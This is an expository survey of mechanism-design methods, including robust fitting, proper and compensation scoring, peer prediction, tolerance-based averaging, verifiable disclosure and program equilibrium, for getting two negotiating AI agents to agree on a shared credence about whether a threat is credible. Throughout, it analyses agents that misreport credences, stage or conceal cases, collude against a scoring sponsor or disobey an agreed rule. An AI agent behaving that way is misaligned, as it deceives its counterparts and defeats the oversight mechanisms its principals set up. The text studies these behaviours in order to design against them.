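In the simplest case, two agents have true values of 2 and 0, and the procedure fits one constant to both reports. Each agent wants the constant to be close to its own value. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, which is 1 if both agents report truthfully. If the first agent reports 4 instead, the mean becomes 2, which is that agent's true value.

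Minimizing absolute error removes this incentive. With honest reports, every constant from 0 to 2 gives the same total error, and the paper's tie-breaking rule picks the one closest to zero, which is 0. If the first agent reports 4, the tie extends from 0 to 4 and the rule still picks 0. The result is always a median of the reports, so exaggerating doesn't help.

Dekel and colleagues prove that minimizing absolute error is strategyproof, even against groups of agents who lie together, if each agent supplies one value and the model class is *convex*. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its models. The class of all constants is convex, and so is the class of all straight lines. The theorem doesn't cover a list containing only the candidates 0.05 and 0.30, because that list isn't convex.

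Squared error, like any other convex loss that grows faster than linearly, fails for every convex class that contains at least two models but can't fit every possible set of values exactly. Losses that grow more slowly than linearly can fail too. If the loss is the square root of the distance and the values are 1, 2, 4 and 6, the best-fitting constant is 2, but the agent at 6 can raise it to 4 by reporting 4.

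Removing the incentive to misreport makes the fit less accurate. In the example with values of 2 and 0, the mean has a total squared error of 2, while the constant 0 has a total squared error of 4. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that this factor of 2 is the best guarantee any deterministic strategyproof rule can give when fitting a constant. For a model with $d$ coefficients the factor is $d+1$, so it is 3 for a straight line. Their rule minimizes a weighted sum of absolute errors, with weights that depend only on public information. They also cite a laboratory study in which people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof line-fitting method.

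Like the median, these rules wouldn't stop a store manager who always wants more stock, or a Threatener that always wants a higher credence.

#### Yes-or-no outcomes

Absolute error is also the wrong loss for yes-or-no outcomes. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains that it rewards a forecaster for stating the median rather than the mean. The median is a sensible summary of reported real numbers, such as several experts' estimates of a frequency. But the median of a list of zeros and ones discards the frequency, which is why absolute error gave a credence of 0 for the record of 6 in 40.

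Minimizing absolute error is not strategyproof when each agent supplies several outcomes. In another example from Dekel and colleagues, one agent has outcomes of 1, 1 and 0, and the other has 0, 0 and 1. Honest reports produce a tie, which the rule breaks in favor of 0. If the first agent instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the fitted value becomes 1, and that agent's average error on its true outcomes falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The same lie also helps the first agent under squared error, because it raises the pooled frequency from 1/2 to 2/3, which matches the frequency in that agent's true outcomes.

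Dekel and colleagues propose replacing each agent's outcomes with the constant that fits them best, then fitting a constant to the result. This stops either agent from gaining by lying, but the outcomes become 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, which loses the frequencies that the principals wanted to measure.

### Defending the record

#### A cut-off date

The principals can limit the shared record to cases from before anyone expected an agreement, since nobody could have staged those to influence it. The cutoff date has to be earlier than the start of negotiations, because a principal can start staging cases as soon as it expects an agreement.

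The main drawback of a cut-off is that the old record may be out of date. If developers have since changed how they build agents and the share of commitment types has risen to 0.25, the estimate from the old record will still be 0.15. A cut-off that removes half of the 40 cases also raises the standard error of the frequency from about 0.056 to 0.080.

A compromise is to count later cases at half weight. Threatener would then need six staged cases instead of three to overcome the original 40. Frankel and Kartik cite a similar result about pricing, in which sellers learn more about buyers from a statistic that gives less weight to recent purchases, because buyers then have less reason to distort those purchases.

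#### Independent recording

An independent registrar could log every threat before anyone knows the outcome. Numbering the entries would reveal any erased cases, which addresses the problem in Pei's model. The registrar could also investigate who controls each agent and count all cases from one principal as a single case. If the original 40 cases came from 40 other principals, Threatener's three staged cases would count as one, and the frequency would be $7/41\approx0.17$.

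A principal could get around this by using three companies that appear unrelated. Counting each principal once also discards information about developers that build many agents. The registrar will miss encounters that both sides keep secret, which may include the most serious ones. It also can't observe encounters that happened before it existed.

#### Weighting cases by cost

Financial benchmarks face the same threat as the shared record. Contracts worth about 200 trillion dollars depended on LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' reports of their borrowing costs, and traders asked colleagues to submit false rates that would make their own positions more profitable. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study benchmarks based on actual trades. Suppose a trader gains $R$ for each unit by which the benchmark moves. If a trade of size $s$ has weight $f(s)$ in the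 benchmark, and distorting its price by one unit costs $\gamma s$, then manipulation pays when

$$R\,f(s)>\gamma s.$$

Small trades are cheap to distort, so they should have almost no weight. In the best scheme, a trade's weight rises with its size and then levels off, which keeps traders with very large stakes from buying too much influence. If traders can secretly split their trades, weights should be proportional to size, so that splitting gains them nothing.

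Suppose that carrying out each of the 40 original threats would have cost 50, and that the principals weight every case in proportion to this cost. A staged threat that costs 2 then counts as only 0.04 of a case, and three of them raise the frequency from 0.150 to 0.153. To get above 0.2, Threatener must add staged threats with a total weight of more than 2.5 original cases, which costs more than 125 however many threats it stages. Staging is then profitable only if Threatener expects at least seven later concessions.

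The weights must depend on what the threatener *would* lose by carrying out the threat. A bluffer loses nothing when refused, so weighting by actual losses would remove every bluff from the record and give a frequency of 1. But weighting by hypothetical losses doesn't stop Target's side from staging bluffs, since faking a threat that would be very damaging to carry out is as easy as faking a small one.

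Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. If 10 of 40 cases have full weight and the other 30 have a tenth of that weight, the frequency is about as precise as one calculated from 16 equally weighted cases. The remaining evidence comes mostly from large encounters, which may not resemble the one the agents face.

Deterring all manipulation can make an estimate less accurate. In one of Duffie and Dworczak's examples, weights that deter every trader from manipulating give a mean squared error of about 0.167, while weights that leave a fifth of traders willing to manipulate give about 0.16. Principals may likewise do better to tolerate a few staged cases than to discard many honest ones.

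#### Robust fitting

The principals could also calculate the frequency in each of several independent registers and adopt the median. This turns yes-or-no outcomes into real numbers, which suit the median. Suppose five registers have 400 cases each and frequencies of 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. If Threatener's principal captures one register and sets its frequency to 1, the median rises to 0.16 at most, whereas the mean could rise to 0.32.

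With small registers, the median can be easier to manipulate than the pooled record. If the original 40 cases are divided into five registers of 8, containing 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 commitment types, the median frequency is 0.125. Adding one carried-out threat to a register with one commitment type raises that register's frequency to $2/9\approx0.22$, which becomes the new median. Threatener needs to stage only one case instead of three. Robust fitting therefore needs a large record, but cut-off dates, strict recording and unequal weights all leave the principals with less data.

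## Eliciting what only one agent knows

The shared record leaves out whatever only one side has seen. Suppose Target's principal has a private file of 20 more refused threats, 9 of them from commitment types. The shared record gives a credence of 6/40 = 0.15, but all 60 cases give 15/60 = 0.25. Target gains by keeping the file secret, because at 0.15 a commitment type makes no threat, whereas at 0.25 Target has to concede 20.

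Any common credence prevents the conflict, even one that leaves out the file. But that credence is less accurate, and an agent whose own evidence contradicts it has less reason to act on it. To bring in private evidence, the principals could pay for accurate reports, accept unpaid reports within some tolerance, or have the agents exchange messages or proofs.

### Paying for accurate reports

Suppose both agents adopt whatever credence $r$ Target reports. A sponsor later charges Target $b(r-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if Threatener turns out to be a commitment type and 0 if it doesn't. This is the quadratic loss scaled by $b$, and it is proper, so a Target with no other interests would report its true credence. If Target moves its report away from that credence by $d$, its expected charge rises by $bd^2$.

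A Target at 0.25 can avoid the concession by reporting 0.20. This gains it 20 and costs it $0.05^2b=0.0025b$, so the sponsor needs a $b$ above 8,000. At that scale, an honest Target at 0.25 owes 4,500 if Threatener is committed and 500 if it is bluffing. These are enormous sums for a dispute over 20, and they get worse as Target's credence approaches the threshold:

| Target's true credence | Shading needed to reach 0.20 | Scale $b$ needed to deter it |
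|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 500 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 8,000 |
| 0.22 | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 200,000 |

No finite $b$ makes every Target honest. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that this is true of any decision that depends on what interested parties believe. In their example, a city asks $n$ experts how likely an extreme weather event is and then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. One expert has ties to a construction company, and another owns real estate that would lose value near a barrier. If the experts' outside stakes total up to $\gamma$ and the city has a budget of $\beta$ for paying them, then under any payment scheme there are beliefs for which the decision differs from the intended one by at least

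$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\times\text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity measures how fast the intended decision changes with the experts' beliefs. If spending is $\ell$ times the average credence, the bound is roughly $\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n}$.

The slope $\ell$ appears squared because a steeper rule gives experts more reason to misreport and makes each misreport more damaging. The threat game has the steepest rule possible, a jump at 0.2. Suppose instead that Target could make a partial concession, which rises steadily from 0 at a credence of 0.1 to 20 at a credence of 0.3. With $b=1{,}000$, Target would shade its report by 0.05 and save 5. Under the all-or-nothing rule with the same $b$, any Target with a credence between 0.2 and 0.34 would report 0.20 and save the full 20. A gradual rule helps only if commitment types accept partial concessions.

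Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that comes close to their bound for one family of gradual decision rules. It concentrates the incentives where the decision responds most to beliefs. The same idea reduces the largest possible charge in the threat game from 8,000 to 1,280. The quadratic loss gives equal weight to decision makers with every possible threshold. A loss that keeps this weight only for thresholds between 0.15 and 0.25 still deters the same lie by a Target at 0.25.

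The principals could also ask someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a security firm that has seen the same 20 cases. Threatener might bribe the firm, but bribery is easier to prevent than misreporting by a firm with its own stake, because a rational briber won't pay more than it stands to gain. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that a large enough budget stops bribery completely if the decision responds gradually to beliefs.

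### Cancelling the stake

A sponsor that can't outweigh Target's stake might try to cancel it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain seems too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so has reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's *compensation rule* pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. Boutilier proves that payments make honesty optimal exactly when they have this form.

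In the threat game, the sponsor would pay Target 20 whenever Target's report makes it concede. Target would then gain nothing by reporting a low credence, so even a tiny $b$ would make honesty its best choice.

The sponsor has to know the stake, but a good estimate is enough to reduce the cost. If Target really loses 21 by conceding and the sponsor pays 20, a stake of 1 remains, and a $b$ of just over 400 deters a Target at 0.25. More generally, if the sponsor knows every payoff to within a range of width $\delta$ and always uses, say, the midpoint, an expert can gain at most $\delta$ by misreporting. Boutilier also considers hiding the decision rule so that the expert can't tell which lie would help, but this wouldn't work on Target because it knows its own threshold.

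The harder problem is finding someone to pay the compensation. If Threatener pays, it gives back the 20 it has just extracted. If an outsider pays, the outsider is funding the threats, and Target no longer has any reason to resist them. Boutilier recommends compensation for experts whose interests are small compared with the decision maker's or well aligned with them, but Target's interests meet neither condition.

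### When nobody observes the outcome

All these payments depend on the sponsor eventually learning Threatener's type. If both agents follow the agreed rule, the sponsor never learns it, because a commitment type makes a threat only when Target is going to concede. Asking for a forecast of whether Threatener will carry out a threat doesn't help either, because under the agreement Threatener never carries one out.

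Economists and computer scientists have studied a milder version of this problem, in which a decision maker sees only the outcome of the chosen action. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a model by Chen and Kash in which an expert reports the probability of each outcome under each action, the decision maker picks an action by a rule fixed in advance, and the expert's payment depends on the outcome. An ordinary proper score can reward misreporting in this model. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6, action B succeeds with probability 0.1, and the decision maker picks whichever looks more likely to succeed. The expert expects a quadratic loss of 0.24 if A is chosen but only 0.09 if B is chosen, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The expert therefore does best to report a probability below 0.1 for A, so that the decision maker picks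 B.

The standard remedy is to give every action some chance and to divide the score by that chance. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains why this works. If the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $\varphi_a$ and the expert's ordinary expected score for that action is $S_a$, the expert expects

$$\sum_a \varphi_a\cdot\frac{1}{\varphi_a}\,S_a=\sum_a S_a.$$

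The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't raise its expected score by steering the decision.

In the threat game, a lottery would occasionally make Target refuse when it would otherwise concede. If this happens once in 100 threats, the sponsor has to multiply the charge by 100, so an honest Target at 0.25 would owe 450,000 whenever a refusal revealed a commitment type. The lottery also causes real conflict, with an expected joint loss of $0.01\times0.25\times150\approx0.38$ per encounter. Below the threshold the lottery fails because there is no threat to refuse, so someone would have to inspect Threatener directly.

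Randomising seems unavoidable with an ordinary score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that rules out honest scoring, for a broad class of scores, when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. The paper also lists alternatives to randomising, including Boutilier's compensation, outcomes that someone can observe before the decision, and scoring two experts against each other so that their scores sum to zero.

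The principals also have to choose which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The first succeeds 70% of the time and leads to a major failure 5% of the time, while the second succeeds 75% of the time and leads to a major failure 20% of the time. Someone who asks only about success and failure would pick the second, which is the wrong action. Asking only whether Threatener is committed could similarly miss the difference between threats that would do moderate harm and threats that would be catastrophic.

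### Scoring Threatener on its own type

Threatener knows its type, so asking it seems to require a smaller $b$. Suppose both agents adopt Threatener's reported probability that it is committed. A bluffer's true credence is 0, and it has to report slightly more than 0.2 to win a concession. It loses about $0.04b$ by doing so, so a $b$ of 500 is enough to deter that lie, compared with the 8,000 needed for Target.

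But Threatener also controls the evidence. A bluffer can report 1 and, if the lottery makes Target refuse, carry out the threat so that its report looks accurate. Suppose carrying out the threat lowers its payoff by 50, as it does for a commitment type. The bluffer then expects $0.99\times20-0.01\times50=19.3$ from lying and incurs no penalty. The payment therefore gives bluffers a reason to act like commitment types, which is the opposite of what the principals want.

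*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) finds a similar danger in a market where Alice and Bob bet on an outcome and then vote on it. The price reflects the outcome Alice expects if Bob is unlikely to trade, but if he is likely to trade, she sets a price that lets them vote together and split the profit. A score for Threatener should therefore depend on inspecting how it works, because its conduct is too easy to stage.

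### Markets and collusion

Even a prediction market with many informed traders can leave one agent able to distort the forecast. In a *market scoring rule*, each trader who changes the forecast receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) analyses such a market when the traders also care about the decision that follows. If the market is otherwise efficient, others correct every early distortion, so only the last trader's incentives matter. The paper's analysis doesn't rule out that this trader will push the forecast away from the truth. A Target that trades last therefore faces the same choice as a Target that reports alone.

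*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses a simpler model, in which the market forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts and influences the outcome. If every trader has a small weight, the forecast comes close to one that remains correct after people react to it, but a trader with a large weight can make it wrong. A market on one Threatener's type would probably have only a few traders. Wüthrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which manipulated prices persisted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little trading.

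Scoring several agents separately also lets them collude. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Each receives 1 minus the squared error. Honest reports earn them 2.38 in total if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report 60%, they earn 2.52 or 1.92, 0.14 more in either case. They can split the surplus so that each is better off.

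At the scale needed for the threat game, agents have a large incentive to collude. If a sponsor scores two agents with credences of 0.15 and 0.35 at $b=8{,}000$, they can both report 0.25 and save 160 between them whatever Threatener's type is. This collusion is less damaging than most, since 0.25 is the average of their true credences and the principals only want one number. But any common report between about 0.243 and 0.269 also saves them money at the sponsor's expense.

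With two agents, each can be paid its own score minus the other's. Each still does best to report honestly, because its report doesn't affect the other's score. The payments always add up to zero, so the pair gains nothing by colluding and needs no sponsor to fund the payments. With $m$ agents, Neyman and Roughgarden subtract $(m-1)^2$ times the score of the other agents' average report and add a term that removes the remaining ways to profit by colluding.

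The outside stake remains after the fix. With $b=8{,}000$ and honest reports of 0.15 and 0.35, Target would owe Threatener 2,400 if Threatener turned out to be committed, so the principals would have replaced a dispute over 20 with a much larger bet.

### Peer prediction

If nobody will ever observe the truth, the sponsor can use *peer prediction*, which scores agents against each other's reports. Suppose two observers study Threatener and each either sees signs of commitment or doesn't. Under their common prior, an observer who sees signs should assign probability 0.7 to the other seeing them, and an observer who doesn't should assign 0.2. The sponsor turns each report into a forecast of the other's report and applies the quadratic loss. An observer who saw signs expects a loss of 0.21 for reporting them and 0.46 for denying them.

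The calculation uses the common prior, which is what the principals are trying to find. If the sponsor wrongly uses 0.9 and 0.6, the observer who saw signs expects a loss of 0.25 for an honest report and 0.22 for a false one.

Later versions partly remove this requirement. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) reviews several, starting with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each agent reports what it saw and what it expects the others to report, and these predictions are used in place of the prior. The original version needs a very large group, but some of its successors work with small ones. In Kong and Schoenebeck's own version, the sponsor doesn't need to know the prior either, but the agents must still share one, so it is no use to agents that lack a common prior.

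These methods also have dishonest equilibria. If all the observers agree to say "signs" when they see none and "no signs" when they see some, their reports match as often as if they were honest. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for a large class of mechanisms, at least one such relabelling always pays at least as much as honesty. Under their own mechanism, which needs more than two agents, honesty pays the same as a relabelling and more than any other equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy.

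*Self-resolving markets* score early forecasters against a later agent who knows more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) gives an upper limit on how much anyone can gain by misreporting, and the limit is lower when the later agent has more information. But the later agent has to be honest too. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer prediction method that handles outside stakes, so no method they know of would stop Threatener from exaggerating.

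### Unpaid reports with a tolerance

Clifton's 2021 proposal, *collaborative game specification*, discourages exaggeration without using payments. If one agent exaggerates too much, the other refuses to average their reports, and they reach no agreement.

Clifton illustrates this with a noisy version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve (C) or drive on (D). If both drive on, they crash. In one equilibrium the first driver drives on and the second swerves, and in the other they swap roles. They should play the equilibrium with the higher total payoff. Each agent $i$ sees the payoffs with a random error $\epsilon_i$, and a positive error makes it think that the first driver should drive on.

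By default, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that looks better to it. A quarter of the time, the first agent's error is positive and the second's is negative, so both drive on. In another quarter of cases, the signs are reversed and both swerve.

Under collaborative game specification, the agents first report what they saw. Each may distort its report by $\delta_i$ in the direction that favors it, so $\delta_1$ is positive and $\delta_2$ is negative. They average the two reports and play the better equilibrium of the resulting game if

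$$|\epsilon_1+\delta_1-\epsilon_2-\delta_2|<8\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the errors. Otherwise each goes back to its default. In the simulation, $\sigma$ was 0.5 and each agent could distort its report by 0, $\sigma/3$, $2\sigma/3$ or $\sigma$. Clifton ran 1,000 repetitions to find the average payoffs for the default policies and for the combinations of distortions. Treating the choice of distortion as a game between the developers, Clifton found a single equilibrium.

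Clifton chose the cut-off of $8\sigma$ by trial and error and expects real training would tune it. The cut-off looks too loose to discourage lying. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, two agents that both distort by the full $\sigma$ would exceed it only about once in 90,000 encounters, so 1,000 runs would probably contain no refusals. These distortions do little harm because they are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average. But the agents have no reason to stop at $\sigma$ if larger lies are available.

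A tighter cut-off discourages lying but also rejects more honest reports. With a cut-off of $2\sigma$, two honest agents fail to agree about 16% of the time because their errors differ by more than that. If one of them distorts its report by $\sigma$, the failure rate rises to about 26%. This extra risk deters lying only because the other agent will refuse a report that differs too much from its own. If it accepted every report, the first agent could exaggerate without limit. Since honest agents sometimes see very different things, any rule that refuses some reports will sometimes refuse an honest one.

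The same choice arises in the threat game. Suppose the agents average their reports if these differ by no more than some tolerance. If Threatener honestly reports 0.35 and Target wants an average of 0.20, Target has to report 0.05, a difference of 0.30. A tolerance of 0.25 prevents this and still accepts honest reports of 0.15 and 0.35. But it also rejects honest reports of 0.05 and 0.40, as if one of them were a lie. The agents then go back to their own priors, and if Threatener still expects Target to concede, a commitment type makes a threat that Target refuses, which is the conflict the procedure was supposed to prevent.

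Clifton takes the idea of refusing suspicious reports from earlier game theory, including Morrow's *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* (1994). Morrow argues that the problems of sharing information and dividing gains interfere with each other, so an arrangement between states can solve one but not both. Averaging with a tolerance fits this description, since it gets more honest reports by giving up some agreements.

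Developers could train agents to use the method by having them imitate human demonstrations, or could extract a model from an agent that doesn't represent one explicitly. Clifton warns that agreeing on a model could make matters worse. Two agents might settle on a model that underestimates how often early-warning systems falsely report a nuclear launch, and then keep their weapons ready for immediate launch. Training agents to write down utility functions and maximise them might also encourage them to make decisions that way in situations where it is dangerous.

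The method also gives the developers the same problem as their agents. To choose good reporting policies, the developers need to know how private models vary, and Clifton's formal version assumes that both train their agents on the same distribution of situations. That distribution is a common prior, so the developers would first have to agree on it.

### Reaching agreement by conversation

Agents that share a prior but have different information can reach agreement just by telling each other their credences. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, 1 to 9, and Threatener is committed in states 3 and 4. The first agent learns whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The second learns whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8 or is 9. The actual state is 1.

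1. The first agent announces 1/3. This rules out states 7–9.
2. The second agent announces 1/2. Everyone now knows that the state lies in 1–4.
3. The first agent announces 1/3 again. In state 4 it would have announced 1, so the second agent rules out state 4.
4. The second agent announces 1/3, and they agree.

Scott Aaronson's 2005 work limits how long such conversations take. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, restates the result. If $N$ agents share a prior, and a message takes at most $g$ steps to reach everyone, then each pair's estimates come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, except with probability $\delta$, after a number of messages of order

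$$\frac{N g^2}{(\delta\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For two agents in direct contact, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 80,000 times a constant. It doesn't depend on the number of possible states. While the agents disagree, their estimates follow an unbiased random walk with steps of about $\varepsilon$. The walk can't last long because the estimates must stay between 0 and 1.

Nayebi extends this to agents without a common prior. They exchange messages, narrow down the states they consider possible, and check after each round whether some single prior fits everyone's current beliefs. Once one does, they adopt it and continue as in Aaronson's protocol. With $N$ agents and $D$ possible states, each agent can narrow its information at most $D-1$ times. Nayebi argues that while the agents disagree, at least one of them narrows its information about every $N$ messages, so they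 need on the order of $N^2D$ messages to find a common prior. The bound is the same if the agents send rough categories such as high, medium and low instead of exact numbers.

This argument doesn't seem to cover the simplest kind of disagreement. Suppose one agent's credence is 0.15, the other's is 0.35, and neither has any private evidence. No single prior fits both agents, and when they announce their credences, neither learns anything that rules out a state. Conversation can't settle their disagreement because they have no private evidence to reveal.

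Building a common prior may also take a lot of communication. Nayebi proves that, for one natural class of protocols that first build a common prior, the number of bits in the worst case grows at least in proportion to $D$ times the distance between the agents' priors. Among the earlier work Nayebi compares, the 2025 protocols by Collina and co-authors need no common prior and suit agents with limited computing power, but they don't tolerate noisy messages.

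All these protocols assume honest messages. Nayebi leaves out strategic misreporting and notes that it can only make agreement harder. In the nine-state example, if the first agent falsely announces 1 at step 3, the second concludes that the state is 4 and becomes certain that Threatener is committed. The second agent cannot detect the lie, because state 4 fits everything it has seen and heard.

### Proof instead of talk

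Lying doesn't work if agents can prove what they say. Clifton points to Hyun Song Shin's 1994 paper *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, which studies agents that can verifiably disclose part of what they believe.

Proof can reveal what an agent knows even if disclosure is voluntary, because the other agent can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose that Target's evidence supports a credence of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35 with equal probability, that Target can prove which, and that Threatener can demand more when the adopted credence is higher. If silence led both agents to adopt the average of 0.20, a Target at 0.05 or 0.15 would rather disclose. Silence would then imply 0.25 or 0.35, an average of 0.30, so a Target at 0.25 would disclose too. Only a Target at 0.35 gains nothing by disclosing, so Threatener can infer 0.35 from silence.

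The argument requires everyone to know that Target has evidence. If there is an even chance that it has none, and the credence without evidence is 0.20, the average credence given silence is about 0.23. A Target whose evidence supports 0.25 can then stay silent and pass as one with no evidence, while a Target with no evidence is assigned a credence above 0.20. The principals can decide in advance how to interpret silence, but this also determines who bears the burden of proof.

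Disclosure also has to be complete. Target could prove that each of the 11 bluffs in its private file is genuine but withhold the 9 commitment types. The frequency of commitment types in the combined record would then be $6/51\approx0.12$, which is further from the full frequency of 0.25 than the frequency in the shared record was. A consecutively numbered log would expose the missing cases.

An agent may also fear that the other side will exploit what it discloses. Suppose Target's credence is 0.35. If Threatener learns this, it can demand almost 35. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies computer agents that can read each other's programs and make disclosure depend on what they find. Target's program could reveal its credence only if Threatener's program commits to demanding no more than 20. Otherwise, Target's program would refuse the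 demand and reveal nothing.

Ordinarily, an agreement has to give each type of agent at least as much as it could get by posing as another type. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need this condition, because no type can pose as another when disclosure is verifiable. In their equilibria, the agents disclose their information and carry out the agreed actions. If one deviates, the others punish it and disclose nothing to it.

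The agents that shared every prior could have avoided the conflict described earlier if Target had been able to prove how much it would lose by conceding. Some Targets would lose 20 and others 50, and Threatener couldn't tell them apart. A Target that could prove it would lose 50 would show that it was going to refuse, so a commitment type would not threaten it. The chance of a carried-out threat would fall from 0.07 to zero.

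When Threatener holds the proof, it can help or hurt Target. If commitment types can prove their commitment, Target concedes to them and refuses everyone else. When the shared credence without proof and the true probability are both 0.25, proof reduces Target's expected loss from 20 to 5. But when both are 0.15, proof raises that loss from 0 to 3, because commitment types that would have made no threat now prove their commitment and collect 20. A low shared credence therefore protects Target only if Threatener can't prove its type or Target has committed to ignoring the proof.

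## Securing participation and compliance, and acting without agreement

An agent can refuse to take part in a procedure for setting a common credence, or take part and then ignore the result. Both choices depend on what the agent expects to get by acting on its own prior.

### Deciding whether to join

Suppose a commitment type thinks that, without a procedure, Target would refuse a threat with probability $q$. It also thinks that the procedure will return a credence above 0.2 with probability $r$. If it joins, it expects $20r$. If it stays out, it can make no threat and get 0, or threaten and expect

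$$20(1-q)-50q=20-70q.$$

It therefore joins when $20r$ exceeds the larger of 0 and $20-70q$.

| Probability that Target refuses | Expected payoff from staying out | Chance of a high credence needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.5 | above 0.825 |
| 0.10 | 13 | above 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 6 | above 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0 | above 0 |

The Threateners that most need the procedure are the least willing to join, because their overconfidence that Target will concede both causes the conflict and makes staying out look profitable.

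A bluffer is harder to attract than a commitment type, because it loses nothing when Target refuses. At $q=0.2$ it expects $20\times0.8=16$ from staying out, so it joins only if $r$ is above 0.8. If $r$ is 0.5, only commitment types would join. But Target could then infer that any Threatener that stays out is bluffing, and refuse its threats. Bluffers would then get nothing by staying out, so they would join too.

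Target makes a similar calculation. Let $p$ be its own credence that Threatener is committed, $m$ the probability it gives to receiving a threat if there is no procedure, and $s$ the probability it gives to the procedure returning a credence above 0.2. Once threatened, Target can lose 20 by conceding or expect to lose $100p$ by refusing, and it picks the smaller loss. It joins when

$$20s<m\times\min(20,\,100p).$$

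With $p=0.15$, $s$ must therefore be below $0.75m$. A Target that is sure it will receive a threat joins if $s$ is below 0.75. If both agents put the chance of a high credence at 0.5, both gain by joining. Threatener expects 10 instead of 6, and Target expects to lose 10 instead of 15.

These conditions depend on what each agent believes about the other's beliefs. Threatener's $q$ comes from its guess about Target's prior, and Target's $m$ comes from its guess about $q$. Suppose Threatener has $q=0.2$ and so is certain to threaten, but Target puts the chance of a threat at only 0.4. Target then joins only if it puts the chance of a high credence below 0.3, while Threatener joins only if it puts that chance above 0.3. If they agree on that chance, at least one of them stays out, even though both might have gained by joining.

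Clifton's speculation that Threatener might itself seek a common prior rests on such beliefs, but Clifton gives no rule for deciding in a particular encounter. Agents that lack a common prior will probably disagree about $q$ and $m$ too, so a rule would have to work despite that disagreement.

The principals should also sign before anyone can calculate the result. Once both agents have applied the formula to the shared record, they know the result, $r$ is either 0 or 1, and one of them may do better by staying out. If the result is 0.15, a Threatener with $q=0.2$ expects 6 from staying out and nothing from joining. If the result is 0.25, a Target with a private credence of 0.15 does better by staying out.

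### Acting on a credence the agent does not hold

Suppose both agents have joined, the procedure returns 0.25, and Target's private credence is 0.15. The agreement requires Target to concede and lose 20, but Target expects to lose only 15 by refusing, so it refuses if it is free to choose. A commitment type that relied on the agreement then carries out its threat, and the procedure has caused the conflict the principals wanted it to prevent.

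The principals can avoid this in two ways. They can build the shared credence into Target's decision rule, so that Target never compares it with its own credence. Or they can make disobedience expensive. If Target forfeits a deposit $F$ when it wrongly refuses, it complies when

$$100p+F>20.$$

A deposit slightly above 5 is enough if Target's credence is 0.15, and one slightly above 20 is enough whatever Target believes. Both are far smaller than the charges in the thousands that a sponsor needed to get honest reports. A refusal is easy to see, but nobody can see whether Target reported its true credence.

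Target may also want to disobey by conceding when it is supposed to refuse. If the procedure returns 0.15 but Target privately believes 0.35, a threatened Target would rather concede and lose 20 than refuse and expect to lose 35. A Threatener that suspects this has a reason to threaten anyway. To stop Target from conceding, the deposit must be above 15 in this case, and above 80 if Target is certain that Threatener is committed.

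A commitment type needs no separate penalty when the result is low. If Threatener is sure that Target will follow the rule and refuse, it would lose 50 by threatening. So most of the problem is convincing Threatener that Target is bound by the rule.

### Reading the other agent's code

The most direct evidence would be Target's own program. Each principal could submit a program that uses the shared credence if the other program does too, and otherwise uses that principal's private credence. Game theorists call a pair of such programs a *program equilibrium* if neither principal could do better by submitting a different program.

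Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe two conditional programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. An earlier theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

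Agents from different developers won't be exact copies, so CliqueBot's test would fail if applied to whole agents. It could still work if the principals apply it only to a small shared module that computes the credence and chooses the action. They would then have to check that the rest of each agent can't override the module.

Proofs about whole programs are harder to get. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that researchers have achieved proof-based cooperation only for programs written in a specially designed logical language. In a 2013 open tournament, arbitrary programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

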